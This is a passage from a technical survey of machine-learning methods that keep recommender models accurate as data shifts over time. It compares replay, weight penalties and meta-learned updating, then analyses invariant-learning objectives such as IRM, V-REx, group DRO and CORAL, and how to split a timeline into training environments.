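| Adressa, network model | Recall@20 | 0.412 | 0.393 (EWC) | 0.094 |
| Shopee search clicks | AUC | 0.781 | 0.773 (replay) | – |

Discarding old data hurt performance on local businesses, check-ins and jobs, where people's preferences last. A Yelp period contains about 1.3 interactions per user, so a model trained on the latest period alone can learn very little about each user's tastes. But sparse data alone doesn't make forgetting harmful. An Adressa period has about one click for every eight readers, yet the model trained only on new data beat both alternatives, because recommending news depends mostly on knowing which stories are current.

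The very low scores of full retraining on Adressa are better evidence against weighting all old data equally than against keeping any of it. Full retraining gives a three-week-old click the same weight as one from this morning. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the model also had to pick out the clicked article from 999 others the reader had not clicked. Those probably included expired stories, which a real news site could have removed before ranking.

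Results on Criteo support the same reading. Training on sixteen days of equally weighted data produced a worse ranker than fine-tuning on the latest day. Using a penalty to preserve some influence from earlier days produced the best ranker of the three, but only by 0.002.

### Replay

Replay puts old examples back into the loss, so the gradient again reflects errors on them. If replayed examples make up a share *r* of each training batch, each update in the single-weight model moves it toward fitting a mixture in which old data has weight *r*, so repeated updates no longer drive the old data's influence to zero. This is consistent with the KuaiRecV2 results, where the replay score fell much more slowly after Day 4.

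On Yelp, replay achieved about a third of full retraining's gain over fine-tuning. On Adressa, it did slightly worse than fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues concluded that replay is a compromise between full retraining and fine-tuning, with accuracy between theirs. An operator who knows which of the two works better may therefore want more or less old data than a fixed buffer provides.

Replay did worse on the Shopee data, where click AUC fell from 0.781 to 0.773 and purchase AUC from 0.894 to 0.881. In a longer, 90-day run, replay got steadily worse. Wang and colleagues attribute that decline to old patterns that "never recur", noting that the mix of items kept moving away from its starting point. They also attribute it to overfitting, because replay trains on the same click data several times.

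The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations. The difference matters because overfitting would make replay harmful even if every old pattern came back, but an operator could still keep older signal with a method that doesn't reuse the same examples. Replaying old examples that the model had never trained on would help tell the two explanations apart. Until someone does this, the Shopee result is a good reason to test replay before adopting it for click data, but weaker evidence that older behaviour has no value.

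### Weight penalties and priors

An operator can also discard the old examples and keep a summary of how firmly they determined each weight. Suppose the previous weights minimised the loss on old data. The slope of that loss is then zero at those weights, and for small changes its rise is approximately quadratic. Ignoring interactions between weights, the update minimises

$$\hat L_{\text{new}}(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i H_i\,(w_i-w_{i,t-1})^2 .$$

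Here $\hat L_{\text{new}}$ is the total loss on the new examples, and $H_i$ is the curvature of the old loss, meaning how sharply that loss rises when weight *i* moves. Changing a weight therefore adds a large penalty if the old data constrained it tightly, and almost none if it hardly affected the old loss.

For a single weight, if the new data's loss has curvature *h*, the update closes the fraction

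$$a=\frac{h}{h+\lambda H}$$

of the gap. A user with two new clicks has a small *h*, so the update barely changes that user's weights. A user with 200 new clicks has a much larger one. The penalty thus adjusts the rate of forgetting to the amount of evidence, which plain fine-tuning does only crudely. If the operator also adds each day's curvature to the running total, $\lambda=1$ gives all days equal weight, as full retraining does. A smaller $\lambda$ discounts older days exponentially. At 0.9, for example, the newest of many equally informative days ends up with a weight of 10%.

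Ouyang and colleagues derive this penalty from Bayes' rule. The previous model supplies the *prior*, a distribution over plausible weights before the new data arrives. They applied the penalty to logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. LinkedIn's version of logistic regression has a shared part plus a small separate model for each member and each job. In the job-recommendation test, they kept the shared part fixed and updated the small models every 12 hours.

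Fine-tuning did badly in that test partly because Ouyang and colleagues ran the optimiser until it converged. Logistic regression normally has one best solution, so the starting weights have little influence once training converges. A member's small model then mostly reflects the latest 12 hours of activity, which may be a couple of clicks. A neural network trained for a few small steps would probably forget less.

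The prior's 0.1% deficit slightly understates its gap with full retraining, because the prior-based models were updated twice a day and the fully retrained model only once. In about half the tests, the prior-based models therefore had data that was 12 hours newer. Fine-tuning had the same advantage but still showed a 4.4% deficit, so on this dataset forgetting hurt performance far more than newer data helped.

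LinkedIn then tried the method on promoted jobs, with updates every six hours. An A/B test against the old system found no significant difference in revenue. Training the model took 71% less time, and the whole process took 31% less. In the offline test, accuracy had dipped in the last two of 15 updates, presumably because errors from the quadratic approximation build up. The production system therefore runs a full retraining about every four days.

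Penalties have been less effective in neural networks. EWC closed only about 13% of the gap between fine-tuning and full retraining on Yelp, and about 6% on Gowalla. EWC estimates curvature from squared gradients, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that such an estimate may be far from the true curvature because it is taken at one point from a small batch of data. The quadratic approximation also holds only for small parameter changes, but a model that must learn a new catalogue of videos every week needs large ones.

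A very strong penalty on changing the weights makes it hard for the model to learn from new data. Wang and colleagues tested the extreme case at Shopee by training part of the model on 14 days of browsing sequences and then freezing that part. The partly frozen models beat ordinary daily updating after 28 days, but their advantage faded over the 90-day run.

### Learning how to combine old and new weights

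All these methods leave the operator to choose how strongly to hold on to the past. Zhang and colleagues proposed learning this from data, in a method they call sequential meta-learning. Its simplest form is a weighted sum,

$$W_t=\alpha W_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\hat W_t,$$

where $W_{t-1}$ is the previous model and $\hat W_t$ is a model fitted to the new data. The full method replaces this sum with a small neural network, the transfer network, which can combine different parts of an embedding in different ways.

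Training alternates between two steps. The first holds the transfer network fixed and adjusts $\hat W_t$ so that the combined model fits period *t*. The second holds $\hat W_t$ fixed and adjusts the transfer network so that the combined model predicts period *t*+1. Once the system is live, it is tested on each new period before the transfer network trains on that period's data, so no future data leaks into the predictions. Over many periods, the network learns which mixtures of old and new have tended to work for the next period.

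In 2020 this method achieved a recall@20 of 0.475 on Yelp and 0.450 on Adressa, compared with 0.414 and 0.163 for full retraining. An update on Yelp took about 90 seconds, compared with around 25 minutes or more for full retraining. Training the transfer network on the current period instead of the next one reduced accuracy by 19% on one dataset and 35% on the other, so most of the method's benefit seems to come from training it on the next period.

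The comparison doesn't show that old data is unnecessary, because the full-retraining baseline weighted all periods equally. A version that favoured recent data might have done much better, especially on Adressa. On Yelp, the improvement came mainly from new users and items, and the two methods were about equal for existing users and items. Sequential meta-learning therefore seems to have preserved long-term preferences about as well as full retraining, while adapting faster to new users and items.

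The advantage also depended on the model. Ding and colleagues applied two versions of the method to their network model on Yelp and got a recall@5 of 0.190 and 0.177, compared with 0.234 for plain fine-tuning. They suspect the transfer network was too complex for that model. Their own, simpler way of combining old and new representations reached 0.328, compared with 0.292 for full retraining, but on Adressa it only matched fine-tuning.

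A learned transfer step has another limit. It learns how long changes have usually lasted, so an unusual event gets the usual treatment.

### Slow and fast learners

Zhu and colleagues, at the retailer JD.com, presented another approach in 2024. They keep two older versions of the model beside the working one. The *slow learner* is a copy of the working model from the end of the previous period. The *fast learner* is a running average of the working model's weights, updated at every training step:

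$$\theta_{\text{fast}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fast}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{work}} .$$

An extra loss compares the working model with these two older versions. For each pair of a clicked and an unclicked example, let *u* be the working model's score for the clicked example minus its score for the unclicked one, and let *v* be the same difference for an older version. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-(u-v)})$, which falls as *u* rises relative to *v*. Its gradient is strongest when *u* is far below *v*. If the working model scores both examples equally (*u* = 0), the gradient is at 88% of its maximum when the older version ranked the pair correctly by 2 (*v* = 2), and at 12% when it ranked the pair wrongly by 2 (*v* = −2).

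Training can therefore recover old signal without any stored examples. But the pairs all come from new data, so this loss does not protect patterns missing from today's log, such as the behaviour of users who did not visit. Zhu and colleagues report that the method outperformed existing approaches on real click data. They designed it to improve future accuracy, and they criticise most work on continual learning (training on a sequence of datasets) for concentrating on past tasks.

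At Shopee, Wang and colleagues instead put the knowledge they wanted to protect in separate weights. One network learns general patterns from browsing sequences and trains on new data every day. Another learns to predict clicks and purchases. It uses the first network's output but can't change its weights, so training for one objective no longer overwrites weights learned for the other. Click AUC was 0.787, against 0.784 when both objectives updated the same weights on the same schedule. A single network with as many weights as the two combined also reached only 0.784, so the gain doesn't come from size alone. The browsing network can still forget what it learned last month, although this did no visible harm on this data.

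### Testing a checkpoint before release

After training by any method, an operator can also compare the new checkpoint with the one in service on held-out examples and release the new one only if it does at least as well. This can stop a damaging update from reaching users, but it can detect only problems that appear in those examples.

In the luxury item example, a model refitted on the night of the promotion to that day's data would easily pass a test on the same day's shoppers, but it would do worse than the old model once the discount ended. A better test set would include ordinary days, weekends and the last comparable promotion, with separate scores for inactive users and rarely bought products.

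Requiring a new checkpoint to do well on every old test set would be too strict. The KuaiRecV2 model would have failed a Day 1 test every day from Day 2 onwards, even though its accuracy on current clicks was higher three weeks later. An old test set is worth keeping only while accuracy on it helps predict accuracy in the next period. An operator can check this by scoring past checkpoints on both the old test set and data from the period that followed each checkpoint.

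## The case for invariant learning: objectives and the conditions they need

Windows, replay and weight penalties control how much influence old data keeps. *Invariant learning* instead uses old data to find relations between inputs and labels that stayed the same across past periods, and trains a predictor to rely on them. Its advocates argue that a relation that held in every past period is more likely to hold in the next than one that only raised average accuracy.

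### Why variation is a warning sign

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, so a network can do well in training by classifying the background, and then fail on a cow at the beach. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's pictures are on grass, and 90% in another's. Grass is a strong clue in both countries, but its strength varies, which is a reason to distrust it. ERM can't use that variation because it pools the pictures, and with equal numbers of cows from each country, the pooled figure is 85%.

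Shuffling the days of a shop's log loses information about how the data changed over time. Invariant learning therefore keeps the data in separate *environments*, which are subsets that each come from roughly one distribution, such as one week of records.

The argument also has a causal version. In one of the paper's examples, one variable causes the label, and the label causes another. The effect correlates more strongly with the label than the cause does, so a pooled regression gives the effect a coefficient above 0.9 and the cause a coefficient below 0.1. If something later changes the effect without changing the label, the predictions can be wrong by any amount. A regression on the cause alone has the same coefficient in every environment. Under the paper's assumptions, the predictor with the lowest worst-case loss uses only the label's direct causes.

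Arjovsky and colleagues expect ERM to do well when the inputs almost determine the label, as when people label clear photographs. Purchases are much harder to predict from what a shop records, so a model is more likely to rely on misleading clues.

### The IRM problem and its practical penalty

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. It looks for features on which one classifier is optimal in every environment:

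$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e,$$

where $R^e$ is the expected loss in environment *e*. This is a two-level problem. The outer level looks for a low total loss, while the inner level checks, separately in each environment, that no other classifier would do better on the same features. With squared loss or log loss, the constraint means that people with the same features must have the same average outcome in every environment where those features occur.

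The problem is hard to solve because every change to $\Phi$ changes all the inner problems. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces them with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself, and $w$ is a fixed multiplier of 1. The gradient measures how the loss in one environment would change if all predictions became slightly larger or smaller. If it is zero in every environment, rescaling the predictions would not lower the loss in any of them. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much average accuracy can be given up to bring the gradients to zero.

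Arjovsky and colleagues first considered penalising the distance between $w$ and each environment's best classifier, but this penalty fails near the solution. If $\Phi$ shrinks a misleading feature almost to nothing, the best classifier magnifies it again, so the penalty stays high until the feature vanishes completely. The gradient penalty instead falls smoothly as the feature shrinks.

### A promotion badge and a stable preference

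Suppose a shop records two features for each product view. The first is +1 if the product carries a promotion badge and −1 if not. The second is +1 if the product matches the shopper's long-standing preference and −1 if not. The label is +1 for a purchase and −1 otherwise, and the two labels are equally common. The badge feature has a correlation of 0.8 with the label in the first period and 0.6 in the second, so it agrees with the label in 90% and then 80% of views. The preference feature has a correlation of 0.5 with the label in both periods, so it agrees with the label in 75% of views.

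A predictor that multiplies one feature by *a* has an expected squared loss of $1-2a\rho+a^2$, where $\rho$ is that feature's correlation with purchase. The gradient of this loss with respect to a multiplier on the predictor's output, evaluated at 1, is $2a(a-\rho)$. In the pooled data, the coefficient is 0.7 for the badge and 0.5 for the preference.

| Predictor | Loss, period 1 | Loss, period 2 | Average loss | Gradients | Loss if the badge correlation becomes −0.8 |
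|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × badge | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.51 | −0.14, +0.14 | 2.61 |
| 0.5 × preference | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0, 0 | 0.75 |

ERM chooses the badge. The first period alone would favour a coefficient of 0.8 and the second one of 0.6, but their gradients cancel in the average. IRMv1 squares the gradients before adding them, so they no longer cancel. Averaged over the periods, its objective is $0.51+0.0196\lambda$ for the badge and 0.75 for the preference at any $\lambda$. IRMv1 chooses the feature with the lower value, which is the badge at $\lambda=10$, where its value is 0.71, and the preference at $\lambda=20$, where the badge's value is 0.90. The two are equal at about $\lambda=12.2$.

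A model that can combine both features is harder to move away from the badge. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, analysed a pair of features with exactly these correlations, and assumed that the features are independent among buyers and among non-buyers. ERM's combined predictor has an average loss of 0.44 and gradients of about ∓0.085, so the preference predictor beats it only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 44. When the badge correlation reverses, the combined predictor's loss is 1.97. (Kamath and colleagues halve the squared loss, so their figures are half of these.)

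The two training periods provide no evidence that $\lambda$ should be 50 rather than 5. Tuning $\lambda$ on a validation set from the same periods would select $\lambda=0$, because the badge improves predictions in those periods.

This problem affected the original demonstration of IRM, an image task called Colored MNIST in which the colour of a handwritten digit corresponds to the badge and its shape to the preference. ERM's accuracy fell from 87.4% in training to 17.1% once the colours reversed, while IRM's fell from 70.8% to 66.9%. But Kamath and colleagues point out that the IRM settings were chosen partly for how well they worked on the test data. The result shows that a model trained with the penalty can learn the stable feature, but not that an operator could have chosen the right settings without seeing the reversal.

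### V-REx, group robust optimisation and CORAL

*V-REx* penalises differences in the loss itself. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, define it as

$$\min_f\ \sum_e R^e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(f)\big).$$

V-REx allows for the possibility that the next shift may go further in the same direction as past ones. The badge predictor's loss rose from 0.37 to 0.65 between the two periods. Another step of the same size gives 0.93, which is its loss if the badge correlation falls by another 0.2, to 0.4. Even the best badge coefficient for such a period has a loss of 0.84, so the preference is already the better predictor. V-REx favours the preference once $\beta$ exceeds about 24.

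*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) minimises the loss in the worst environment:

$$\min_f\ \max_e\ R^e(f).$$

With the two periods as groups, this method still uses the badge but lowers its coefficient to 0.6. The worst-period loss is then 0.64, which is better than the preference's 0.75. The method guards against any mixture of past periods, but not against a reversal, because no such mixture produces one.

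The result changes if the groups are combinations of badge and purchase, so that people who bought without a badge form their own group. Relying on the badge gives the wrong prediction for everyone in that group, so group DRO stops using it. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) forms its groups this way, which requires knowing the suspect feature in advance.

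They also found that a large network can fit every training example, which brings the worst group's training loss close to zero and leaves group DRO nothing to improve. In a test on celebrity photographs, both ERM and group DRO reached only 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, group DRO rose to 86.7%, while ERM fell to 37.8%. Recommenders that train only once on noisy clicks are less likely to fit their data perfectly, so they may need less of this extra regularisation.

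*CORAL* makes the features themselves look alike across environments. For two environments whose *d*-dimensional features have covariance matrices $C_1$ and $C_2$, it adds

$$\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\|C_1-C_2\|_F^2$$

to the training loss, where the squared norm is the sum of the squared differences between entries. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, applied this to neural networks. Their aim was to adapt a model to a new setting without labels from it, which is convenient where purchases arrive days after the clicks. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) notes that the method captures only second-order statistics (variances and covariances), so other differences can remain.

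CORAL's penalty also fails to detect the problem with the badge. The badge has a variance of 1 in both periods, so its penalty as a single feature is zero. Its relation to purchases changed, but the penalty doesn't use purchases. If instead more students visit but behave as before, CORAL may remove features because they have become more common, even though they still predict well.

### The periods must differ in the right way

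If the badge's correlation had been 0.7 in both periods, its gradients would have been zero and IRM would have kept it. IRM can reject a misleading relation only if that relation has already changed in the training data, so the choice of dates for the split matters a great deal. Splitting one log into two random halves doesn't help, because both halves follow the same distribution. An arbitrary split can also make a stable relation look unstable, for example if it separates shoppers by whether they came back the next day, which a purchase may influence.

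IRM also needs enough environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and $d_e$ others have a relation that varies by environment. They proved that, with unlimited data and linear predictors, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if and only if there are more than $d_e$ environments. The badge example has one changing feature, so its two periods are the minimum required.

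With too few periods, changes in different features can cancel, so an unstable combination of them looks stable. Suppose two promotional signals, discount size and time left, each vary around an average that is positive for buyers and equally negative for non-buyers. In the first period, buyers average 0.8 on one signal and 0.4 on the other, and in the second period the two averages swap. Neither signal's relation to buying is stable, but their sum averages 1.2 for buyers in both periods. If the spread of each signal doesn't change, the same classifier on that sum is optimal in both periods, so it meets IRM's condition. A third period in which both signals averaged 0.2 for buyers would reveal the instability, because the sum would average only 0.4.

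Rosenfeld and colleagues show that with too few environments, there is always a predictor that relies on changing features and has a lower training loss than the best invariant one, so IRM favors it. If each week is treated as an environment, a recommender with 64 changing features would need at least 65 suitably different weeks, and several ordinary weeks in a row may provide little more than one environment.

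The original guarantee is usually more demanding. It requires more than $d-r+d/r$ environments for $d$ inputs and a representation with $r$ independent dimensions, so 100 inputs and ten dimensions require more than 100 environments. The guarantee for risk extrapolation is similarly demanding. In a linear system, it requires three distinct interventions on each input and a record of all the label's causes. A shop doesn't run its weeks as designed experiments, and its log rarely includes causes such as paydays or competitors' prices.

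Arjovsky and colleagues reply that two environments are often enough in practice, and Kamath and colleagues give some theoretical support for this. They consider finite sets of inputs and labels, with environments controlled by a parameter such as the depth of a discount. If every probability is an analytic function of that parameter (roughly, if the function's behaviour over any small range determines it everywhere), then almost any two settings are enough to identify the representations that are invariant over the whole range. If the probabilities are only continuous, even infinitely many settings may not be enough. For example, the operator may learn nothing about a half-price sale from ten weeks of small discounts if shoppers behave differently above some threshold.

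### Something useful must stay stable

Invariant learning also requires usable features whose relation to the label lasts. Suppose the preference's correlation with the label is 0.5 in the first period but 0.4 in the second. Its pooled coefficient is then 0.45, its loss is about 0.80, and its gradients are no longer zero. Using the preference still gives a lower objective than using the badge once $\lambda$ exceeds about 16. Above about 100, however, a predictor close to zero gives an even lower objective, although its loss is close to 1. A usable $\lambda$ therefore lies between about 16 and 100, and the operator has no direct way to find that range.

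Sampling error can have the same effect. If the true correlation is 0.5 in both periods, the correlations measured in two samples of 300 views will differ by 0.1 or more about one time in six. Kamath and colleagues tested this sensitivity with three environments in which an invariant predictor exists. When they changed the rates of agreement by at most 0.5 percentage points, requiring exactly zero gradients made the model predict zero for everyone. In practice, IRM needs a soft penalty and large environments.

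Label shift can make the exact constraint of invariant risk minimization (IRM) impossible to meet. If payday raises every shopper's odds of buying by the same factor, no representation meets the constraint unless the features determine purchases completely. An operator could allow each period its own base rate before comparing how features relate to purchases across periods.

Under pure covariate shift, the full set of inputs already has a stable relation to the label, so Krueger and colleagues don't expect IRM to improve on ERM. V-REx can help a limited model by giving more weight to periods with high losses, but this fails if those periods are simply harder to predict. Suppose the preference predictor has a loss of 0.75 for known shoppers and 1 for newcomers, about whom the shop has no information. Its average loss is 0.775 in a week with 10% newcomers and 0.875 in a week with 50%. With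 these features, V-REx can narrow that gap only by worsening predictions for known shoppers.

### What the gradient penalty can miss

Even when a stable feature exists, IRMv1 can choose the wrong predictor because its gradient checks only the overall scale of the predictions, while the original constraint applies to every value of the features. Kamath and colleagues found an example with two environments. The stable feature agrees with the label 90% of the time in both, and the changing feature agrees 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other.

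With a very large $\lambda$, IRMv1 predicts 0.96 when both features are positive and 0.29 when only the stable one is. The correct averages are 0.95 and 0.38 in the first environment, and 0.93 and 0.50 in the second. IRMv1 is therefore overconfident when both features are positive and underconfident when only the stable one is, and these errors balance so that the best overall scale is exactly 1 in both environments. When the changing feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time, IRMv1's loss is 0.76, compared with 0.56 for ERM and 0.36 for the full IRM solution. Adding more environments of the same kind doesn't help.

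In training, IRMv1 did less badly than its mathematical optimum would. When Kamath and colleagues trained ordinary networks on an image version of this problem, IRMv1 and ERM did about equally badly. IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer when the network processed shape and colour separately.

Complex models can also keep the penalty low without becoming invariant. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that ignores the changing features near the training data and behaves like ERM elsewhere. With 100 changing features, one version differs from the best invariant predictor on fewer than four in a million training examples, so the difference barely affects the penalty. The proof extends to V-REx and similar methods.

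This result is a serious objection to any general guarantee, but it doesn't show that IRM usually fails. It proves that such a predictor exists and can score well, not that training would find it. The theorem can also require a large shift. With ten training periods, it guarantees ERM-like behaviour on about 90% of new examples only if the changing features each move by roughly 3.4 standard deviations. Smaller shifts might cause the same failure, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

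Finding stable relations doesn't guarantee choosing the best one either. Kamath and colleagues describe two features that each have an invariant relation to the label. IRM selects whichever had the lower loss in training, but that feature may be less informative later because its useful values become rare. Kim, Lim and Song (2022), in *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*, show that a model can also fail by relying on too few stable features. For example, a model that recognises ducks only by their webbed feet fails on a duck in a pond, where the feet are hidden underwater. Similarly, a recommender that relies only on long-term preference has little to use for a new shopper. Kim, Lim and Song propose a version of group DRO that favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and argue that it learns a wider range of stable features.

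### Attempts to repair the objectives

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, accept much of this criticism. They show that linear classification needs much stronger limits on the shift than linear regression does, and that invariance can be insufficient even under those limits. This happens when the stable features contain all the available information about the label. If preference alone determined every purchase, a representation that also included the badge would still have the same relation to purchases in every period, so the invariance test would not reject it.

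Their remedy is an *information bottleneck*, which limits how much information the representation carries. If a model can predict equally well without the badge, this limit favors leaving it out. They prove that the remedy fixes important failures of this kind and still works where IRM already succeeds. The condition is unlikely to hold exactly in recommendation, because no set of recorded features fully determines whether someone will buy.

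*Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proposes a small change to the V-REx penalty. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the change as taking the square root of the variance. The badge predictor's losses have a mean of 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.14, which add up to 0.65, the loss in the worse period. With two periods, a penalty weight of 1 therefore reproduces group DRO, and a larger weight guards against shifts beyond those already seen. This makes the penalty easier to interpret, but the choice of weight still depends on how far the operator expects the next shift to go.

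*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that IRM's main guarantee covers only linear representations and classifiers, and develops a nonlinear alternative.

Averages can hide poor performance on difficult examples. *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives these examples more weight within each environment and uses the weights to compute both the prediction loss and the gradient penalty. In the hardest synthetic test, a misleading feature agreed with the label 99.9% and 90% of the time in training, but at most 20% of the time in testing. Accuracy on the worst group was 68.4%, compared with 60.5% when the weights affected only the prediction loss. The advantage shrank to 3.2 points in the easiest version. Every test included a feature that agreed with the label 80% of the time in both training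 and testing, so the results support the weighted penalty only when such a stable feature exists.

An operator who already suspects a particular feature has the simpler option of removing its correlation with the label from the training data. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) study text classifiers that learn which source a document came from and use that to predict its label. Their toolkit includes 19 algorithms, among them IRM, CORAL and group DRO. They found that removing the correlation between source and label remains a strong baseline.

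In the badge example, this means giving the cases where badge and purchase disagree nine times the weight of the others in the first period, and four times in the second. The badge is then uncorrelated with purchase, so plain ERM relies on the preference. But the operator must have recorded the suspect feature. The theory behind the toolkit also assumes that the overall rate of positive labels stays the same, and sales and paydays change it.

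### The price of discarding a changing feature

A relation can vary and still be useful. If the badge's correlation next period is again between 0.6 and 0.8, the badge predictor's loss will be between 0.37 and 0.65, below the preference's 0.75. Kamath and colleagues' combined ERM predictor does better than the preference alone as long as the badge correlation stays above about 0.39, which is much lower than it ever was in training.

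IRM makes this trade-off because it is meant to minimize loss in the worst possible environment, whereas an operator usually cares more about the expected loss in the next period. Suppose the badge correlation reverses to −0.8 with probability *p* and otherwise stays around 0.7. The combined predictor's expected loss is about $0.44+1.53p$, so using the preference alone is better only if *p* exceeds about 20%. If reversals are rarer, invariance raises the expected loss but limits the loss when a reversal happens, which may still be worthwhile if one very bad period would do lasting damage.

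Frequent retraining changes this comparison. If the badge reverses and stays reversed, retraining on the new period gives it a coefficient of −0.8. The badge predictor's loss is then 0.36, less than half the preference's, because a reliable negative relation is as informative as a positive one. If the relation instead flips every period, the retrained coefficient always has the wrong sign. With correlations alternating between 0.8 and −0.8, the badge predictor's loss is 2.92 in every period, so the preference is a much better choice.

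## How a timeline is divided into environments

Invariant learning needs environments that differ, but a shop's log is continuous, with no marked boundaries between environments. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), who built the *Wild-Time* benchmark of tasks whose data change over time, note that a timestamp is not an environment label, because consecutive periods may follow the same distribution.

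Suppose the promotion badge has a correlation with purchase of 0.8 for ten days and 0.6 for the next ten. A boundary after day 10 separates the two correlations, but a boundary after day 5 leaves the change inside the second window, giving the windows correlations of 0.80 and 0.67. The IRM penalty for relying on the badge is then about half as large, so $\lambda$ has to be roughly twice as large before IRM produces a model that relies on the stable preference instead.

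Treating each day as its own environment avoids misplaced boundaries, but the resulting 20 environments still contain only two distinct distributions, so the extra ones add only noise.

### Sliding windows

Yao and colleagues slide a window of *L* periods along a timeline of *T* periods, one period at a time, and treat each position as an environment. This gives $T-L+1$ environments. For example, seven periods and a window of three give five environments (periods 1–3, 2–4, 3–5, 4–6 and 5–7), although the number in the caption to the paper's illustration is four.

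Overlap also changes how much each period counts. If training gives the five windows equal weight, period 4 gets 20% of the total because it appears in three of them. Period 7 appears in only one and gets 6.7%, less than half its share in the data without windows. An operator who has to predict period 8 would usually want period 7 to count more than period 4.

Yao and colleagues applied the windows to IRM, CORAL and group DRO on six tasks. The adapted methods had higher average scores on later periods than the unadapted ones in 13 of 18 comparisons. Group DRO improved on all six tasks, but IRM on only two.

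### Window length and overlap

A long window averages over changes that happen inside it, while a short one contains few examples. Suppose the badge correlation falls steadily by *d* a week over *T* weeks. The variance between the correlations of different windows is

$$\frac{d^2(T-L)(T+L)}{12}\ \text{ for separate windows},\qquad \frac{d^2(T-L)(T-L+2)}{12}\ \text{ for overlapping ones.}$$

With a badge coefficient of 0.7, this drift adds 1.96 times that variance to the average squared gradient. Sampling error adds about $1/n$, where *n* is the number of views in the window. The table gives these contributions in thousandths for a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 over 12 weeks, with 100 views a week.

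| Window length | From drift, separate windows | From drift, overlapping windows | From sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.7 | 7.7 | 9.9 |
| 3 weeks | 7.3 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| 6 weeks | 5.8 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 12 weeks | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

With one-week windows, sampling error contributes more than the drift does, and it also penalises stable features. The preference, for example, would get a penalty of about 7.5 thousandths, nearly as much as the badge gets from real drift. With 10,000 views a week, sampling error would be negligible even in one-week windows. A single 12-week window, on the other hand, hides the drift completely.

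The standard windows overlap and cover five periods for the yearbook photographs and three for the satellite images, which are labelled by land use. Yao and colleagues tested shorter windows on these two tasks and separate windows on all six. The table gives average accuracy on later years, in per cent.

| Task and method | Standard windows | Two-period windows | Separate windows |
|---|---|---|---|
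| Yearbooks, IRM | 80.5 | 79.5 | 77.2 |
| Yearbooks, CORAL | 77.5 | 76.9 | 76.0 |
| Yearbooks, group DRO | 77.1 | 73.4 | 76.9 |
| Satellite images, IRM | 45.0 | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| Satellite images, CORAL | 49.4 | 49.7 | 49.9 |
| Satellite images, group DRO | 43.9 | 45.2 | 48.7 |

Shorter windows lowered accuracy on the yearbooks and raised it on the satellite images. Most of the yearbook differences are no larger than the variation between the three training runs. IRM's gains on the satellite images are clearer, but its best accuracy, 49.7%, is still below ordinary ERM's 54.1%.

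Overlapping windows beat separate ones in 14 of the 18 comparisons, the opposite of what the drift formula would suggest. Six of those 14 come from two hospital tasks, where only two three-year blocks of data precede the test period. Under the stated formula, two blocks give either two windows that don't overlap or a single window, so it is unclear what the hospital comparison measured. Without the hospital tasks, overlapping windows do better in eight of 12 comparisons. The paper says its main results use separate windows, but the numbers match those for overlapping ones.

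### Grouping by known events

An operator can also draw boundaries around known events, for example by putting promotion days in one environment and ordinary days in another. This assumes that the event changed behaviour and that the change began and ended with it. If shoppers postpone purchases until a sale, the second assumption fails because the "ordinary" days before the sale are already unusual.

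An operator needs environment labels only during training, so it can define them using information that arrives too late to be a model input, such as a competitor's sale that it discovers a week afterwards. Pooling all promotions gives two environments, while treating each promotion as its own environment gives more variety but fewer examples per environment. Either way, each environment needs its own base rate, because promotions raise purchases overall.

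### Inferring environments from the data

When the important events are unknown, an algorithm can search for a grouping. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel introduced in 2021, first trains an ordinary reference model. It then assigns examples to groups so that the reference model violates the invariance condition as much as possible, and trains an invariant model on those groups.

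In the badge example, this works well if the reference model relies on the badge. EIIL would put views where badge and purchase agree in one group and the rest in the other. The badge's correlation with purchase is then +1 in the first group and −1 in the second, while the preference's correlation is still 0.5 in both, provided the two features are independent among buyers and among non-buyers. But if the reference model relies on the preference, EIIL makes the preference look unstable instead. EIIL therefore assumes that ordinary training picks up the misleading feature first.

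Heterogeneous risk minimisation, also from 2021, alternates between grouping the data using the features that currently seem unstable and using those groups to improve its estimate of which features are stable. A poor initial grouping can carry over into the next round.

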